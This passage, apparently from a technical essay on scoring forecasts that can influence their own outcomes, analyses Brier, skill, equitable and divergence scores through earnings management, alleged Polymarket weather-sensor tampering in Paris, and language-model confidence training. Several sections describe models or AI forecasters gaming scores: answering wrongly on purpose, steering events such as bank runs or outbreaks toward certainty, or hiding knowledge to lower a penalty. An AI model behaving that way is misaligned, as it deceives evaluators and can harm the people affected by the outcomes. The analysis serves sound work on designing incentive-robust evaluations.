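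In the same survey, 78% of the executives admitted to sacrificing long-term value to smooth earnings. Smoothing makes results vary less from one period to the next, so it is much like giving up value to reduce outcome uncertainty. The executives also tried to keep earnings and announcements predictable, and to avoid setting a precedent for disclosure that would be hard to maintain. That last response has no counterpart in the concert example, where the site has to publish something. A forecaster who is free to stay silent may respond to the risk of a bad score by forecasting less.

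The 78% figure does not measure how many managers steered towards their own forecasts. Managers have other reasons to want smooth earnings, including a belief that uncertainty about a company's prospects lowers its share price. Many of their targets are forecasts by outside analysts, and a company can also make these easier to meet by persuading the analysts beforehand to expect less. Investors also punish a shortfall more than a pleasant surprise, whereas the Brier score penalizes errors in both directions.

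A company's published forecasts and earnings don't show whether a manager predicted the result or steered it. If the manager forecasts earnings of $2.00 per share and the company reports exactly that, the manager may have forecast well, changed the accounts or postponed maintenance.

### The temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport

A suspected case of steering in April 2026 involved a thermometer used to settle bets on Polymarket. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and a contract's price serves as a rough probability. Its users bet on each day's highest temperature in Paris, and Polymarket settled those bets using a single automatic weather station that Météo-France, the national weather service, ran at Charles de Gaulle airport.

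The temperature at the station jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each jump produced the highest reading of the day. On 15 April the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C before it rose to 21.9°C within 12 minutes, while the humidity dropped sharply.

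A few bettors made large profits from this. The stakes and odds below come from MyToken's *Prediction Markets' Manipulation Problem Deepens as France Probes Weather Rigging*, which draws on Financial Times reporting. The exact profit for 15 April comes from NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

| | 6 April | 15 April |
|---|---|---|
| Probability implied by the price | 0.2% | 0.5% |
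| Amount staked | Under $30 | $119 |
| Amount won | $13,990 | $21,398 |

Other accounts broadly agree on these winnings. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim put them at $14,000 and $20,000 in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. But Mealha's *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* gives a much larger figure for 6 April, almost €30,000. Bets on the two days totalled roughly $1.4 million, and each day's volume was more than double the usual.

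The circumstances are suspicious. No other weather station in the area recorded the spike, according to an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps that NPR reported. The winning bet on 15 April was also 20 times the trader's typical wager, and the trader later deleted the account. Météo-France sent technicians to inspect the station and then complained to the airport police of tampering with an automated data processing system. The agency told DL News that it was relying on physical findings on one of its instruments as well as the sensor data.

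All this makes a natural cause unlikely, but it doesn't show who interfered with the instrument or how. A well-timed bet doesn't prove that the bettor touched the sensor, and the popular theory that someone used a hair dryer began as speculation on internet forums.

The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May, according to a statement by the French gambling regulator, the ANJ, quoted in *France orders ISPs to block access to Polymarket* (iGaming Capital, 2026). In July the ANJ still wrote only that sensors "may have been hacked", and the investigation appears to have led to no charges so far. On 16 July the ANJ's president ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket. *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (ANJ, 2026) gives the promotion of illegal gambling as the ground for the order, and *France blocks access to Polymarket website* (Kar-Gupta, 2026)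 reports a further concern that some wagers could be manipulated.

If the allegation is true, whoever did it only had to change the reading on which the contracts paid out, not the weather itself. Any verification scheme has the same weakness, because somebody or something has to record events. Insurance Journal mentions a similar complaint from an Israeli journalist, who said that Polymarket users had applied pressure to change a story about missile strikes.

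Altering a record can still do harm, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the airport's readings for take-offs and landings. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali, one of those who reported the spikes, warned that false data could be dangerous.

Polymarket responded by switching to an instrument at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, from 19 April. Mealha reports that Polymarket let the disputed results stand and gave no refunds. The bets still seem to depend on one station. Settling them on the median reading from several stations would make tampering harder, and would have excluded a spike that appeared at only one.

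A bet also differs from a Brier score in rewarding steering most when the event seems unlikely. An honest forecaster who gives an event a 0.5% chance already has an expected Brier loss of only 0.005, so making the event certain would gain almost nothing. The bettor on 15 April got back about 180 times the stake. If the market had put the chance at 80%, the bettor would have got back only 1.25 times the stake.

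The bettor's payment depends on how far the outcome differs from what other people expected, so the most profitable event to cause is one that almost everyone has ruled out. The ANJ warns in *Prediction market platforms* that a player who can influence an event's probability has a financial reason to bring about a bad outcome. If the allegation is true, the Paris case is fairly good evidence that money attracts attempts at manipulation, but weaker evidence about the certainty incentive, because these bettors profited from an unexpected outcome.

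### Language models that state their confidence

Developers can train a language model to answer a question and state how likely its answer is to be correct. The stated probability is a forecast of whether the answer is correct. Because the model also chooses the answer, it can affect the outcome it is forecasting.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) begins with the usual practice of giving a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. This reward ignores confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model loses nothing by claiming to be certain.

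A model rewarded only with a Brier score for its stated confidence can do better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Let r be the chance that its best answer is right. If the model gives that answer and honestly states r, its expected reward is −r(1 − r), or −0.16 when r is 80%. If it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0%, its reward is 0, the highest possible. Its confidence is then perfectly calibrated even though its answer is useless. Damani and colleagues see this as a risk in two earlier training methods that reward calibration alone, especially for larger models.

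Their own method, which they call RLCR, adds the two rewards together. The model gets one point for a correct answer, minus the squared gap between its confidence and the result. With an honest confidence, the expected reward is

r − r(1 − r) = r².

| Chance that the answer is right | Reward for confidence alone | Reward with a point for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 |
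| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

The combined reward always rises with the chance of being right, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer. It also does best by stating its true confidence, because the extra point doesn't depend on the confidence it states. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

This is the curve G(p) = p² from the bank example, so the bonus still rewards the forecaster for making the event happen. The certainty incentive remains, but it is useful here because the evaluator has directed it toward correct answers.

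If the bonus for a correct answer were only half a point, the expected reward would be r² − 0.5r, which is negative whenever r is below 50%. A model facing a hard question would then do better to answer wrongly on purpose. Under the Brier score, a full point is the smallest bonus that prevents this for every value of r, because an unexpectedly correct answer can lower the confidence part of the score by at most one point. That happens when the model says 0% and is right.

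The proof extends to any proper score for which that loss has an upper limit, provided the bonus is large enough to offset it. The logarithmic score has no such limit. With a bonus of one point, a model trained on it would score higher by deliberately answering wrongly unless its best answer had at least about a 65% chance of being right. A five-point bonus would lower that threshold to about 2%, but no finite bonus would bring it to zero. An evaluator who prefers the logarithmic score can solve this by limiting the confidence the model may state. With limits of 1% and 99%, the loss is at most log 99, or about 4.6, so any larger bonus is enough.

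Damani and colleagues tested the combined reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering general knowledge, science and mathematics. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so their figures are not comparable with the squared errors in Murphy's decomposition.

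| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the confidence reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and removed nearly all of the calibration error. In a separate run on mathematics problems, calibration error was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with the correctness reward alone, while accuracy was almost the same (72.7% and 72.9%).

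Part of the improvement came from asking the model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When the researchers left that step out at test time, the calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only on correctness to reason in the same way reduced its error only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement evidently came from the reward.

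A calibration error of 0.21 on the unfamiliar question sets is still large. When the model gave several incompatible answers to one of these questions, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

These results show that the combined reward works without much loss of accuracy. The main comparison includes no model that learned to answer questions from a confidence reward alone, so it doesn't test how a model behaves when it has an incentive to answer wrongly. The reward could reinforce deliberate failure in such a model only after the model happened to try it during training, which might take a long time for a small model that usually tries to answer correctly.

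## Skill scores against a reference forecast

A Brier score of 0.16 is hard to interpret by itself because it is good for events that happen half the time and poor for events that almost never happen. Meteorologists therefore compare a forecaster's score with that of a reference forecast, a simple baseline that anyone could have issued. The usual choice is climatology, the event's long-run frequency. If it rains on 30% of days, the reference forecast is 30% every day.

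The Brier skill score expresses the comparison as a proportion:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average Brier score) / (reference's average Brier score).

A perfect record scores 1, one only as good as the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. According to Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the UK Met Office use skill scores as headline measures.

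A reference forecast might also reduce an influential forecaster's incentive to steer outcomes. If the forecaster makes an outcome easier to predict, the reference may score better too, so comparing the two scores might cancel the forecaster's gain. This depends on where the reference comes from and whether the evaluator subtracts its score or divides by it.

### A fixed long-run frequency

Suppose the evaluator takes the reference forecast, a probability π, from past records. Jolliffe and Stephenson set the reference's score to its long-run value, π(1 − π), which is known before the first forecast. Dividing by this constant changes the scale but not which forecast scores best, so the skill score is proper for a forecaster without influence. It also leaves an influential forecaster with the same incentives as the Brier score, so the ticket site still publishes 95%.

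| Published forecast | True probability | Expected skill if π = 50% | Expected skill if π = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.360 | 0 |
| 95% | 83.75% | 0.405 | 0.070 |
| 100% | 85% | 0.400 | 0.063 |

In the last column, 80% of past concerts sold out, so an honest site only repeats the historical record and gets a skill score of zero. It can get a positive score by exaggerating, even though it knows no more about concerts.

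The site can appear to do better than the best possible forecaster. A skill score of 1 requires perfect foresight, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) sets a lower ceiling, the skill of the best forecast possible with the available information. For a concert with an 80% chance and a 50% reference, that ceiling is 0.36, while the exaggerating site's expected score is 0.405. An evaluator who knew the ceiling could treat a long record above it as a sign of steering, but Wheatcroft argues that nobody can expect to know how well a perfect probabilistic forecast would score.

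Some AI evaluations use a constant reference. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) ranked AI agents on 330 questions about events between January and March 2026. For each question, an agent could list up to five answers and give each a probability. Its score was 1 minus the sum of the squared gaps between those probabilities and the result, so an agent scored 0 if it abstained and −1 if it was completely confident in a wrong answer. The best agent, GPT 5.5, gave the right answer its highest probability on 25% of questions, and many agents scored worse than if they had abstained.

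Goel and colleagues prove that their score is proper. Their agents were predicting a replay of past news, so they could not affect the answers. In a live setting, the same score would reward agents for influencing the answers. An agent that honestly gave one answer 80% and another 20% would expect a score of 0.68, but it would score 1 if it could make either answer certain.

### Subtracting the reference's score

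An evaluator can instead subtract the two Brier scores on the same outcome. Wheatcroft calls this difference "relative skill" and prefers it because, unlike the ratio, it is not biased in small samples. In one example, two systems are equally good and have normally distributed errors, so the skill of one relative to the other should average zero, but with ten forecasts the ratio averages −0.25.

Subtraction also cancels outcome uncertainty exactly. If the event's true probability is q, the reference expects a Brier score of (π − q)² + q(1 − q), and the forecaster expects (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster's expected advantage is therefore

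(π − q)² − (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q), which caused the trouble under the Brier score, is gone. But q still appears in the first square, so if a forecaster can influence q, it gains by moving q away from π.

The score is still strictly proper, because the subtracted term depends only on the outcome. An honest forecaster's expected score is now (q − π)², which has the same curvature as before, but its minimum moves from 50% to π. The forecaster therefore gains by making the reference forecast wrong rather than by making the outcome certain.

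The calculation that follows extends the concert example and comes from no published source. Let c be the fixed point, α the influence strength and d the amount by which the site overstates c, so that p = c + d and q = c + αd. The expected advantage is

(c − π + αd)² − (1 − α)²d².

If α is below one half, this is largest at

d = α(c − π) / (1 − 2α),

as long as the resulting forecast lies between 0 and 1. For the concert, c is 80% and α is 0.25, so the site overstates the fixed point by half the distance between it and the reference.

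| Reference | Best forecast | True probability | Expected advantage if honest | Expected advantage at best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 83.75% | 0.090 | 0.101 |
| 60% | 90% | 82.5% | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 75% | 78.75% | 0.010 | 0.011 |

A reference of 50% gives the same result as the Brier score because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. With a reference of 90%, the site understates the chance of a sell-out to push the actual chance further below 90%.

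A reference of 80% makes the site honest, but the evaluator would have to know the fixed point already to choose it. This reference also gives an honest site an expected advantage of zero, so the site gets no reward for working out the forecast. A rough estimate of the fixed point still helps. With a reference of 70%, the site publishes 85%, exaggerating a third as much as it would under the Brier score.

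Even a perfect reference fails to prevent steering if the site's influence is strong. With α = 0.6 and a reference of 80%, the expected advantage is 0.2d², where d is the distance between the site's forecast and 80%. This is zero for an honest forecast and positive for every other. The site therefore does best by publishing 0%, the forecast furthest from 80%, which lowers the chance of a sell-out to 32%. Its forecast is then 32 percentage points too low, but it still outscores the reference, which is 48 points too high.

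The choice of reference matters more in the bank example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all true if published. Suppose bank runs have been rare and the evaluator uses a reference of 10%. The three honest forecasts have expected advantages over the reference of 0, 0.25 and 0.64. The AI was indifferent between 10% and 90% under the Brier score, but now it does best by announcing a 90% chance of a run. Disasters usually have low long-run frequencies, so subtracting the reference's score tends to reward causing them. The bets on Paris temperatures rewarded steering in a similar way.

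### Human forecasters against automated guidance

A reference can also be another forecast of the same event. In the US National Weather Service, evaluators have compared human rain forecasts with automated guidance known as MOS, using the difference between their Brier scores. Colin, a forecaster at the Boise office, objects to this practice in *How Traditional NWS Verification Encourages “Hedging”, and a Possible Remedy*. On Colin's scale, a Brier score of 1 is 100 points. If MOS gives a 50% chance of rain and the human gives 0%, the human gains 25 points if it stays dry and loses 75 if it rains. Colin concludes that forecasters will learn to hedge by choosing a probability somewhere between MOS and their true beliefs.

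Honesty earns the highest expected score because the stakes are unequal. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 10% chance expects to gain 16 points by saying 10%, 15 by saying 0% and 12 by hedging to 30%. The difference score is strictly proper here because the human's forecast affects neither the rain nor MOS.

Colin's remedy would create the problem it is meant to solve. It would award the square of the difference between the forecast and MOS when the forecaster departed from MOS in the right direction, and deduct it when the direction was wrong. Suppose MOS says 50% and the forecaster believes 60%. An honest forecast of 60% would earn an average of 0.2 points, while a forecast of 100% would earn an average of 5.

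Colin's other complaint, that the difference in scores can rank forecasters wrongly if they faced different references, is sounder. Suppose one forecaster says 10% against a MOS forecast of 30%, another says 40% against 50%, and it stays dry. The second gains 9 points and the first gains 8, although the first made the better forecast. The difference still gives each forecaster the right incentive.

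### The frequency in the record itself

Evaluators often have no separate long-run frequency, so they use the frequency in the record they are scoring. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, computes its reference this way. The reference's Brier score is then the outcome uncertainty in Murphy's decomposition, so the skill score becomes

skill = (resolution − calibration error) / outcome uncertainty.

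For the earlier set of twenty forecasts, the skill score is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.25 = 0.12. In the version where influence raised resolution to 0.16, the score is 0.60.

*Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (2015) points out that a reference taken from the sample is perfectly calibrated by construction. The forecaster's skill is therefore a potential score, which depends on resolution, minus a deduction for poor calibration. In the example, the potential score is 0.16 and the deduction is 0.04. An evaluator who looked at both parts would at least see which had improved. But Bonavita and Geer (2025) report in the ECMWF memorandum *Forecast verification using Information and Noise* that weather centres do not routinely use such decompositions.

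Dividing by the reference forecast's Brier score changes which outcomes an influential forecaster has an incentive to bring about. If it makes every event happen and forecasts 100% each time, its Brier score and the reference's are both zero, so the skill score is undefined. If it prevents one event and forecasts that correctly too, its skill score is 1. The skill score therefore rewards a mixture of sure events and sure non-events over a record in which every outcome is the same.

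Suppose the ticket site forecasts so many concerts that the sample frequency is close to its expected value. If every concert has a fixed point of 80% and an influence strength of 0.25, the site does best by publishing 80% for all of them (these figures are also new calculations). Exaggerating every forecast makes the concerts more predictable, but it also improves the reference's score. The sample effectively supplies the 80% reference that the evaluator would otherwise have to know.

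However, an honest site then has a skill of zero, because it forecasts the same number every time. When the concerts differ, steering raises skill again. If half have a fixed point of 80% and half have one of 20%, the sample frequency is 50%. The site maximizes its skill by publishing 95% for the popular concerts and 5% for the others, which gives 0.405 instead of the 0.36 it would get honestly. This case is more realistic, because evaluators mostly need forecasts when events differ.

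Strong influence makes the scheme reward dishonest forecasts even when the concerts are identical. With α = 0.6 and a fixed point of 80%, the site could publish 100% for eight concerts in every ten and 0% for the other two. The first group would sell out 92% of the time and the second 32% of the time, leaving the overall frequency at 80%. The site's skill would be 0.20, compared with zero if it honestly published 80% for every concert. It would have reduced the chance of a sellout at two concerts in ten only to create differences it could predict.

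### Murphy on hedging

Using the sample frequency also gives forecasters who cannot influence outcomes a reason to hedge, because each outcome changes the denominator for the whole record. Murphy's *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* compares an individual skill score, computed for one forecast at a time, with a collective score, computed for a whole set. Both are improper, but the individual score can encourage considerable hedging, while the collective score generally encourages only a little. That amount shrinks as the set grows, and the collective score is approximately strictly proper for sets of 100 forecasts or more.

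The individual score can reward misreporting because its denominator depends on the outcome. Suppose the reference forecast is 80%. Its Brier score is 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes the same error count 16 times as much if the event occurs. A forecaster who can't influence the outcome and believes the chance is 80% would get the best expected score by publishing about 98%. *Kairosis* (2024), a paper on combining forecasts, scores questions this way but warns that the result is strictly proper only if the reference is 50%, so competitions should not generally use it to reward forecasters.

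To get a sense of how fast the hedging fades under the collective score, suppose each event independently has an 80% chance of happening, the forecaster publishes the same probability for all of them, and the evaluator discards any record in which all the outcomes are the same.

| Forecasts in the record | Best number to publish |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 81.4% |
| 100 | 80.6% |

With three forecasts, discarding the records in which the event always or never happened leaves only those with one or two events, and in these the event happens 60% of the time on average. When records are longer, the evaluator discards fewer of them, and the main effect comes from the denominator. It is smallest when nearly every event happened, so errors in those records count most, and the forecaster shifts the forecasts slightly towards those outcomes.

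A longer record reduces this kind of hedging but does not remove the incentive to steer. The ticket site's forecasts of 95% and 5% were already the best forecasts for a very large number of concerts.

Evaluators can also repair the formula. Murphy identified some standardized versions of the Brier score that are strictly proper. Robert Winkler's 1994 skill score replaces the average reference score in the denominator with a separate weight for each forecast, as *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) explains. Such repairs can preserve the incentive to forecast honestly when the forecaster cannot influence the outcome, but a strictly proper score for single forecasts still rewards steering the outcome.

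### Equitable scores

Meteorologists have their own flatness requirement, called equitability. A score is equitable if every constant forecast has the same expected score when the event happens at its long-run frequency. The Brier score isn't equitable. If an event happens 80% of the time, always forecasting 80% has an expected score of 0.16 and always forecasting 50% has one of 0.25, although neither forecast distinguishes one occasion from another. In his 2007 slides *Playing the score*, Jolliffe describes how this invites a different kind of hedging. A forecaster that knows it has little skill may do better by abandoning its own judgment and issuing whichever unskilled forecast scores best.

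Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that a proper score for probability forecasts of a yes-or-no event cannot be equitable. Let A(p) be the penalty for forecasting p when the event happens, and B(p) the penalty when it doesn't. The expected penalty at a true probability q is

qA(p) + (1 − q)B(p).

If the score is proper, this must be lowest at p = q, so its slope there must be zero. Writing A′ and B′ for the slopes of the two penalties gives

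B′(p) / A′(p) = −p / (1 − p).

If the score is equitable, the expected penalty at the long-run frequency π must be the same for every p. Its slope must therefore be zero everywhere, which gives

B′(p) / A′(p) = −π / (1 − π).

The ratio has to change with p under the first condition and stay constant under the second, so no score can satisfy both.

The proof covers only scores that average a separate penalty for each forecast, so it leaves out skill scores that use the sample frequency. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspect that propriety and equitability conflict for those scores too. They regard propriety as more fundamental and equitability as largely irrelevant for probability forecasts.

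Equitability requires every forecast to score the same when the event's probability is fixed at π. Removing the certainty incentive would take a different condition, that honest forecasts, those equal to the event's true probability, score the same whatever that probability is.

A score can have the first kind of flatness without the second. The proof also assumes that the penalties change smoothly with the forecast. Taggart and Loveday (2026) drop that assumption in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* and construct a score that is both proper and equitable. For a yes-or-no event, their score depends only on whether the forecast is above the event's long-run frequency, π, and whether the event happens. If the forecast is above π and the event doesn't happen, the penalty is π. If the forecast is at or below π and the event happens, the penalty is 1 − π. Otherwise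 there is no penalty.

When the event's true probability is π, forecasts above and below π have the same expected penalty, π(1 − π), so the score is equitable. Forecasts above π do better when the true probability is above π, and forecasts below π do better when it is below, so an honest forecast is always among the best. But the score is not strictly proper. If π is 50%, forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score, so the forecaster has no reason to be more precise than "more likely than usual".

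Equitable scores can also make the best forecast depend heavily on the local climate. Taggart and Loveday analyze SEEPS, a score that developers use to judge rain forecasts from conventional and AI weather models. It sorts each day into dry, light rain or heavy rain. Suppose a forecaster gives these categories chances of 40%, 50% and 10% in three different places. The best category to forecast is dry where 30% of days are dry, light rain where 50% are dry, and heavy rain where 80% are dry. The best category changes because SEEPS favors outcomes that are more likely than usual for that place.

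For the ticket site, Taggart and Loveday's yes-or-no score is worse than subtracting the reference's Brier score. With π at the fixed point of 80% and an influence strength of 0.25, honest forecasting was the best strategy under subtraction. Under the yes-or-no score, an honest forecast of 80% has an expected penalty of 0.16. Publishing 100% raises the chance of a sell-out to 85%, and publishing 0% lowers it to 60%. Either forecast reduces the expected penalty to 0.12, because the score adds no penalty for exaggerating once the forecast is on the right side of π.

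## Scoring only the calibration term

Skill scores include outcome uncertainty and are meant to offset it with a reference forecast. An evaluator could instead leave that uncertainty out. The expected Brier loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and the incentive to make the outcome more certain comes from the second term. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring the forecaster on the first term alone. They call it the performative divergence because it compares the forecast, p, with q, the probability that results from publishing it.

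If the ticket site overstates the fixed point of 80% by d, the true probability rises by 0.25d, so the divergence is (0.75d)².

| Published forecast | True probability | Expected Brier loss | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77.5% | 0.1800 | 0.0056 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.1600 | 0 |
| 90% | 82.5% | 0.1500 | 0.0056 |
| 95% | 83.75% | 0.1488 | 0.0127 |
| 100% | 85% | 0.1500 | 0.0225 |

The site now does best by publishing 80%, even when its influence is stronger. At an influence strength of 0.6, subtracting the score of a perfect reference led the site to publish 0%. But the divergence at that strength is (0.4d)², which is still lowest when d is zero.

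The penalty for steering does become very small as influence grows. At a strength of 0.97, a site that published 90% would raise the true chance by almost ten percentage points, to 89.7%. Its divergence would be only 0.000009, because the forecast would nearly match the chance it had helped produce.

In the bank example, the honest forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all have a divergence of zero, so none of them is penalized. The AI is therefore indifferent between the three and no longer avoids 60%.

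An AI that is indifferent to outcomes has no reason not to steer them. If it neither gains nor loses from causing a bank run, any other small advantage can determine whether it causes one. For example, a newspaper might sell more copies during a panic.

The score itself can reward steering if the forecaster doesn't know q exactly. Suppose the site believes the chance of a sell-out is either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. Its best forecast is 80%, with an expected divergence of 0.01. If it could make the sell-out certain, it would publish 100% and have a divergence of zero. The gain is much smaller than the 0.16 available under the Brier score, but it still gives the site an incentive to make the outcome certain.

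### Estimating the divergence

The evaluator sees outcomes but not q. The divergence contains a q² term, and no score on a single outcome can have an expected value that contains one.

Two outcomes are enough if they are independent and have the same probability. The evaluator subtracts the forecast from each outcome and multiplies the results:

(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

Each factor averages q − p, so their product averages (q − p)². With a forecast of 80%, the product is 0.04 if both events happen, −0.16 if only one does and 0.64 if neither does. If each event's true probability is also 80%, these cases have probabilities of 64%, 32% and 4%, and the product averages zero.

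With n outcomes under the same forecast, the evaluator can average this product over every pair. If p̂ is the observed frequency, the average simplifies to

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

Boeken and colleagues give the estimator in this form and prove that it is an unbiased estimator of the divergence. The first part is the squared calibration gap from Murphy's decomposition. Chance makes the squared gap too large by q(1 − q)/n on average, and the second part corrects for this.

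For ten events with a forecast of 80%, the estimator gives:

| Events that happened | Squared gap | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| 7 | 0.010 | 0.023 | −0.013 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| 9 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |

The estimate can be negative, even though a squared gap can't be. An honest forecaster sometimes gets a positive score through bad luck, so its average can be zero only if it gets negative scores at other times.

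The correction existed before it was used as an incentive. Siegert's *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits it to Ferro and Fricker, who introduced it in 2012 to measure the calibration of weather forecasts more accurately. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) recommends a corrected estimator for machine learning because it needs far fewer observations. With B groups of forecasts, the number needed grows with the square root of B instead of with B.

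Leaving out the correction would bring back part of the certainty incentive. The expected score would be (p − q)² + q(1 − q)/n, which gives outcome uncertainty a weight of 1/n. The ticket site would publish about 81.3% with ten outcomes per forecast and about 87% with two, compared with 95% under the Brier score.

Removing the negative values would again let a forecaster gain by making events certain. Siegert notes that Ferro and Fricker recommended a modification for such cases, and he suggests another. These may be sensible for describing a set of forecasts. But if an evaluator replaced every negative score with zero, an honest forecaster with ten events at 80% would expect a loss of about 0.008, while one with ten certain events would expect none.

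The estimates are also noisy. For an honest forecast of 80% and ten outcomes, the standard deviation is 0.024, almost twice the expected penalty for publishing 95% instead. Boeken and colleagues point out that this noise doesn't affect which forecast has the best expected score, but it could still matter in practice. A forecaster that learns by trial and error would need many groups of outcomes to learn that exaggeration worsens its expected score. One that dislikes risk would have a reason to prefer events whose outcomes are certain, because an honest score for them is always zero.

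The method doesn't carry over exactly to every proper score. The expected value of anything computed from n yes-or-no outcomes is a polynomial in q. The Brier score's outcome uncertainty, q(1 − q), is also a polynomial, but the logarithmic score's is not, so the logarithmic score's divergence has no unbiased estimator.

For numerical outcomes, such as the number of tickets sold, Boeken and colleagues give an unbiased estimator based on a proper score called the energy score. The estimator takes the average distance between the outcomes and random draws from the forecast, then subtracts half the average distance between pairs of outcomes and half the average distance between pairs of draws. For yes-or-no events, it again estimates (p − q)².

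### When honest forecasts score best

Boeken and colleagues prove that if the original score is strictly proper and a correct forecast exists, the divergence is zero for correct forecasts and positive for all others. This is because the true probability has a better expected score than any other forecast under a strictly proper score, and the divergence is the difference between the two. An unbiased estimate of the divergence has the same expected value, so it gives the forecaster the same incentive. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the forecast influences the event.

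The scheme can reward a harmful forecast if no correct forecast exists. In the stylised Covid-19 example, a forecast of 51% triggers social distancing, which prevents the outbreak, so its divergence is 0.51², or about 0.26. A forecast of exactly 50% makes the outbreak certain and has a divergence of 0.25. The forecaster therefore does best by publishing 50% and letting the outbreak happen.

The proof also assumes that the outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. One concert or one bank run can't provide several draws. Ten nights of the same tour might, but a bad review could reduce sales on every night. If the correlation between any two nights is ρ, the estimator's expected value becomes

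(p − q)² + ρq(1 − q).

This formula and the ticket site calculations in this section are new. Correlation between nights adds outcome uncertainty back into the expected score, with a weight of ρ. If ρ is 0.3, the site does best by publishing about 84%. If either all ten nights sell out or none do, ρ is 1 and the expected score is the same as the Brier score.

The theorem also covers conditional forecasts. For these, the evaluator groups outcomes by the action people took and needs at least two outcomes for each action. Only the forecasts for actions that people might take have to be correct, because the evaluator has no outcomes to check the others against.

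Boeken and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated data with two possible actions. The event has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. One time in three, people choose at random. Otherwise they choose B only if the forecast for A is at most 40% and the forecast for B is at least 40%. Under the Brier score, a forecaster can reduce its expected loss from 0.24 to 0.22 by forecasting 40% for both actions instead of the true chances, because people then usually choose B, whose outcome is more predictable. Under the divergence, the honest forecast has an expected loss of zero and the misleading one about 0.02.

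The tests compared the honest forecast with one that gave 70% for A and 45% for B. Both probabilities are 20 percentage points too high, so the divergence is 0.04. The uncorrected estimates were too high in the smallest samples and improved as the samples grew from 2 to 46 outcomes, while the corrected estimator showed no bias. These results confirm the arithmetic, but both forecasts were fixed, and the simulations included no forecaster trying to improve its score.

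### Unlike events with the same forecast

Most events happen only once, so an evaluator would probably group events that received the same forecast, as in Murphy's decomposition. The events in a group may then have different probabilities, which breaks the assumption that their outcomes share one distribution. The following calculation, which is also new, shows how a forecaster could exploit this.

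Let qᵢ be the true probability of event i, and let q̄ be the average in the group. If the events are independent, each pair contributes (qᵢ − p)(qⱼ − p) on average. Averaging over all pairs gives

(q̄ − p)² − Var(qᵢ)/(n − 1),

where Var(qᵢ) is the variance of the probabilities within the group. Lower scores are better, so the minus sign means that the estimator rewards a forecaster for giving unlike events the same forecast.

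This happens because the correction is designed for events with equal probabilities. The total varies less for a fixed mixture of likely and unlikely events than for the same number of events that all have the average probability. The correction therefore subtracts more than chance added.

In the extreme case, a forecaster gives 50% to both a sure event and an impossible one. One happens and the other doesn't, so the estimate is always 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. An honest forecaster would say 100% and 0% and have an expected score of zero. A forecaster that knows exactly what will happen can therefore improve its score by hiding what it knows.

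The same trick works with less certain events. Suppose ten concerts have an 80% chance of selling out, ten have a 20% chance, and the site has no influence over any of them. The table gives expected scores with and without the correction.

| Forecasts | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20%, honestly | 0.016 | 0 |
| 50% for all twenty concerts | 0.008 | −0.005 |
| Ten mixed pairs, each with its own number near 50% | 0.080 | −0.090 |

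In the last row, the site pairs each popular concert with an unpopular one and publishes 50.1% for one pair, 50.2% for the next and so on. Grouping the forecasts by exact number then gives ten groups of two. Without the correction, this strategy scores badly, but publishing 50% for everything still scores better than publishing honest forecasts, because a larger group has less chance error.

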